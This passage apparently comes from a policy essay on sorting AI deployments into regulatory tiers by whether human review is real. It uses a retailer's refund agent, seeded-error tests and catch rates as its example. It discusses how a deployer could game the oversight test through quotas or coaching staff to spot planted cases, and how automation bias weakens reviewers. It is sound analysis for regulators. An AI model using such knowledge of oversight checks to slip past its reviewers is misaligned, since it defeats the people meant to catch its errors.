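Under fixed conditions like those in the assembled rule, the payment records alone put the retailer in the higher tier, because they show that nobody considers 6,000 of the refunds before the money goes out. The low catch rate would also be enough on its own. To overturn this result, the retailer would need records showing that people did consider those 6,000 refunds, perhaps in a separate system that the inspector missed, and a fair retest in which staff caught at least half of the errors. It could also ask for two classifications. If the software always sends refunds above £100 to staff, and a retest shows that they catch 60 errors out of 100, the larger refunds could move to the lower tier while the smaller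 ones stayed in the higher one.

A weighed-factor test needs more facts. Suppose staff can open customers' photographs and change the amount of a refund, and managers never criticise them for rejecting one. These facts support the retailer. But staff have about a minute per case, the screen preselects "approve", and most refunds never reach them. The higher tier still seems right, though less obviously than before.

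The retailer's best rebuttal would be evidence that the automatic refunds follow a fixed rule. For example, managers may have decided to refund anything under £20 if the courier has scanned the returned parcel, and the software only checks those two facts. In that case, people decided those refunds in advance, and the inspector should give the 6,000 automatic payments much less weight. The rebuttal fails if the agent judges whether each customer's story is believable.

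Under a purposive test, the retailer's tier depends on why the rule exists. If lawmakers wanted people to stop wrong payments, a stop rate of 4.8% puts the retailer in the higher tier. An audit showing that the agent rarely makes mistakes wouldn't change that, because it wouldn't show that people decide. The retailer would need evidence that most wrong payments reach staff and that staff stop them.

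But lawmakers might have wanted a person to consider each customer's case before a refusal. For that purpose, the 6,000 automatic payments are harmless, since those customers got their money. The planted errors provide little evidence about refusals, because all of them were wrong payments. The presumption would keep the retailer in the higher tier for now, but the inspector could plant 100 wrong recommendations to refuse. If staff reversed 70 of them and no refusal went out without review, the retailer would have rebutted the presumption. With the same staff, the retailer could therefore belong in a different tier if the rule had a different purpose, so lawmakers should state the purpose.

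### Quotas and pressure to agree

The retailer might try to make its log look better by ordering staff to reject 5% of refunds, or 200 of the 4,000 cases each month. If staff chose them at random, they would stop about four of the 80 wrong refunds and refuse about 196 good ones. Their catch rate in a seeded test would be around 5%, lower than before the quota, so under this rule the quota would harm customers without helping the retailer.

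Coaching staff to recognise planted cases would be a more effective way to game the test. An inspector can check for this by comparing how often staff catch planted errors with how often they catch real ones that come to light later, for example when a parcel never arrives. If staff catch 80% of the planted errors but only 10% of the real ones, they have probably learned to spot the test, or the planted errors are too easy. *Beyond Tools and Persons* calls this kind of behaviour "tier gaming" and predicts that it will continue in new forms. It recommends independent audits and a role for affected people in disputes about classification. Customers who lost refunds because of a quota could give useful evidence in those disputes.

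Some reviewers face legal pressure to agree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who overrules the software therefore takes a legal risk, even if the override is careful. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to 48.8%. Telling courts how often a system is wrong might make reviewers more willing to disagree with it.

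### Careful review of a good system

When an agent is reliable, careful reviewers approve almost everything, so an approval log can make them look like rubber-stampers. Planting errors in the agent's output tests whether reviewers catch mistakes, even if the agent rarely makes any.

The test can still misclassify a team by chance. Suppose a team catches 60% of errors on average. If the inspector plants only 20, the team has about a 13% chance of catching fewer than half and losing its lower tier. With 100 planted errors, the chance is under 2%. A team that narrowly fails a short test should therefore get a longer one before its tier changes. Chance is unlikely to explain the refund company's result, since catching 12 out of 100 errors is far below half.

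Bauer raises a harder problem: people get worse at overseeing a system when it works well. Reviewers who see a real error once a month may miss it even if they are conscientious. Such a deployment belongs in the higher tier, even if moving it there would feel unfair, because the software is in practice making the decisions. The regulator can consider the system's good record when it sets safeguards within the tier.

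### The cost to small deployers

A shop with 50 refunds a month can't handle 100 planted errors, but it could handle five spread over several weeks. If staff missed all five, that would be fairly strong evidence that they catch fewer than half of errors, because a team that caught half would miss all five only about 3% of the time. Five errors are too few to prove that a review is good, though, so a strict burden of proof would leave most small shops in the higher tier.

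That matters less if the duties also depend on risk. A shop whose agent can't refund more than £30 might only have to keep a log, tell customers that software made the decision and offer them an appeal. A basic record needn't take long either. Utah's draft would have hospitals answer six questions about every AI tool, such as which version is running, who may act on its output and who hears about a failure, and a shop could answer similar questions in an afternoon.

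Testing is expensive for large companies too. Hsu and colleagues note that BNY, an American bank, reports 20,000 employees building agents on its internal platform, and nobody could run a separate seeded test on each agent. They suggest giving such a platform its own profile, with software limits on what any agent built on it can do. Each agent's profile would then rely on those limits, and the platform could generate the simplest profiles largely automatically. A mistake in the limits would affect every agent that relied on them, so an independent tester should concentrate on the limits. Shops that use the same commercial refund software could share the cost of testing it, but each would have to pay for testing its own staff.

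### Dropping human review

A company that gets no credit for weak human review may stop paying for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that keeping a person in the loop is often impractical because decisions happen too quickly, and that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. Some companies would therefore conclude that accepting the higher tier is cheaper than making their review effective.

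In the refund example, customers and the retailer would lose little. Staff spend about 67 hours a month on the 4,000 cases and stop roughly ten wrong refunds. An automated check might stop more. The retailer could also assign the same staff to 800 high-risk refunds, giving them five minutes for each instead of one. This might well stop more errors, although the deployment would stay in the higher tier.

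For other actions the loss would be serious, and a higher tier with more paperwork can't adequately replace a person. Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the appropriate level. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* reserves a tier for tasks that hospitals shouldn't delegate at all, such as diagnoses that are hard to verify and could lead to irreversible harm. Utah's draft would let a hospital use a directive or autonomous system only under an agreement with the state. If lawmakers think a person must decide something, they need to require the lower tier for it, and the classification rule then shows whether the organisation has complied.
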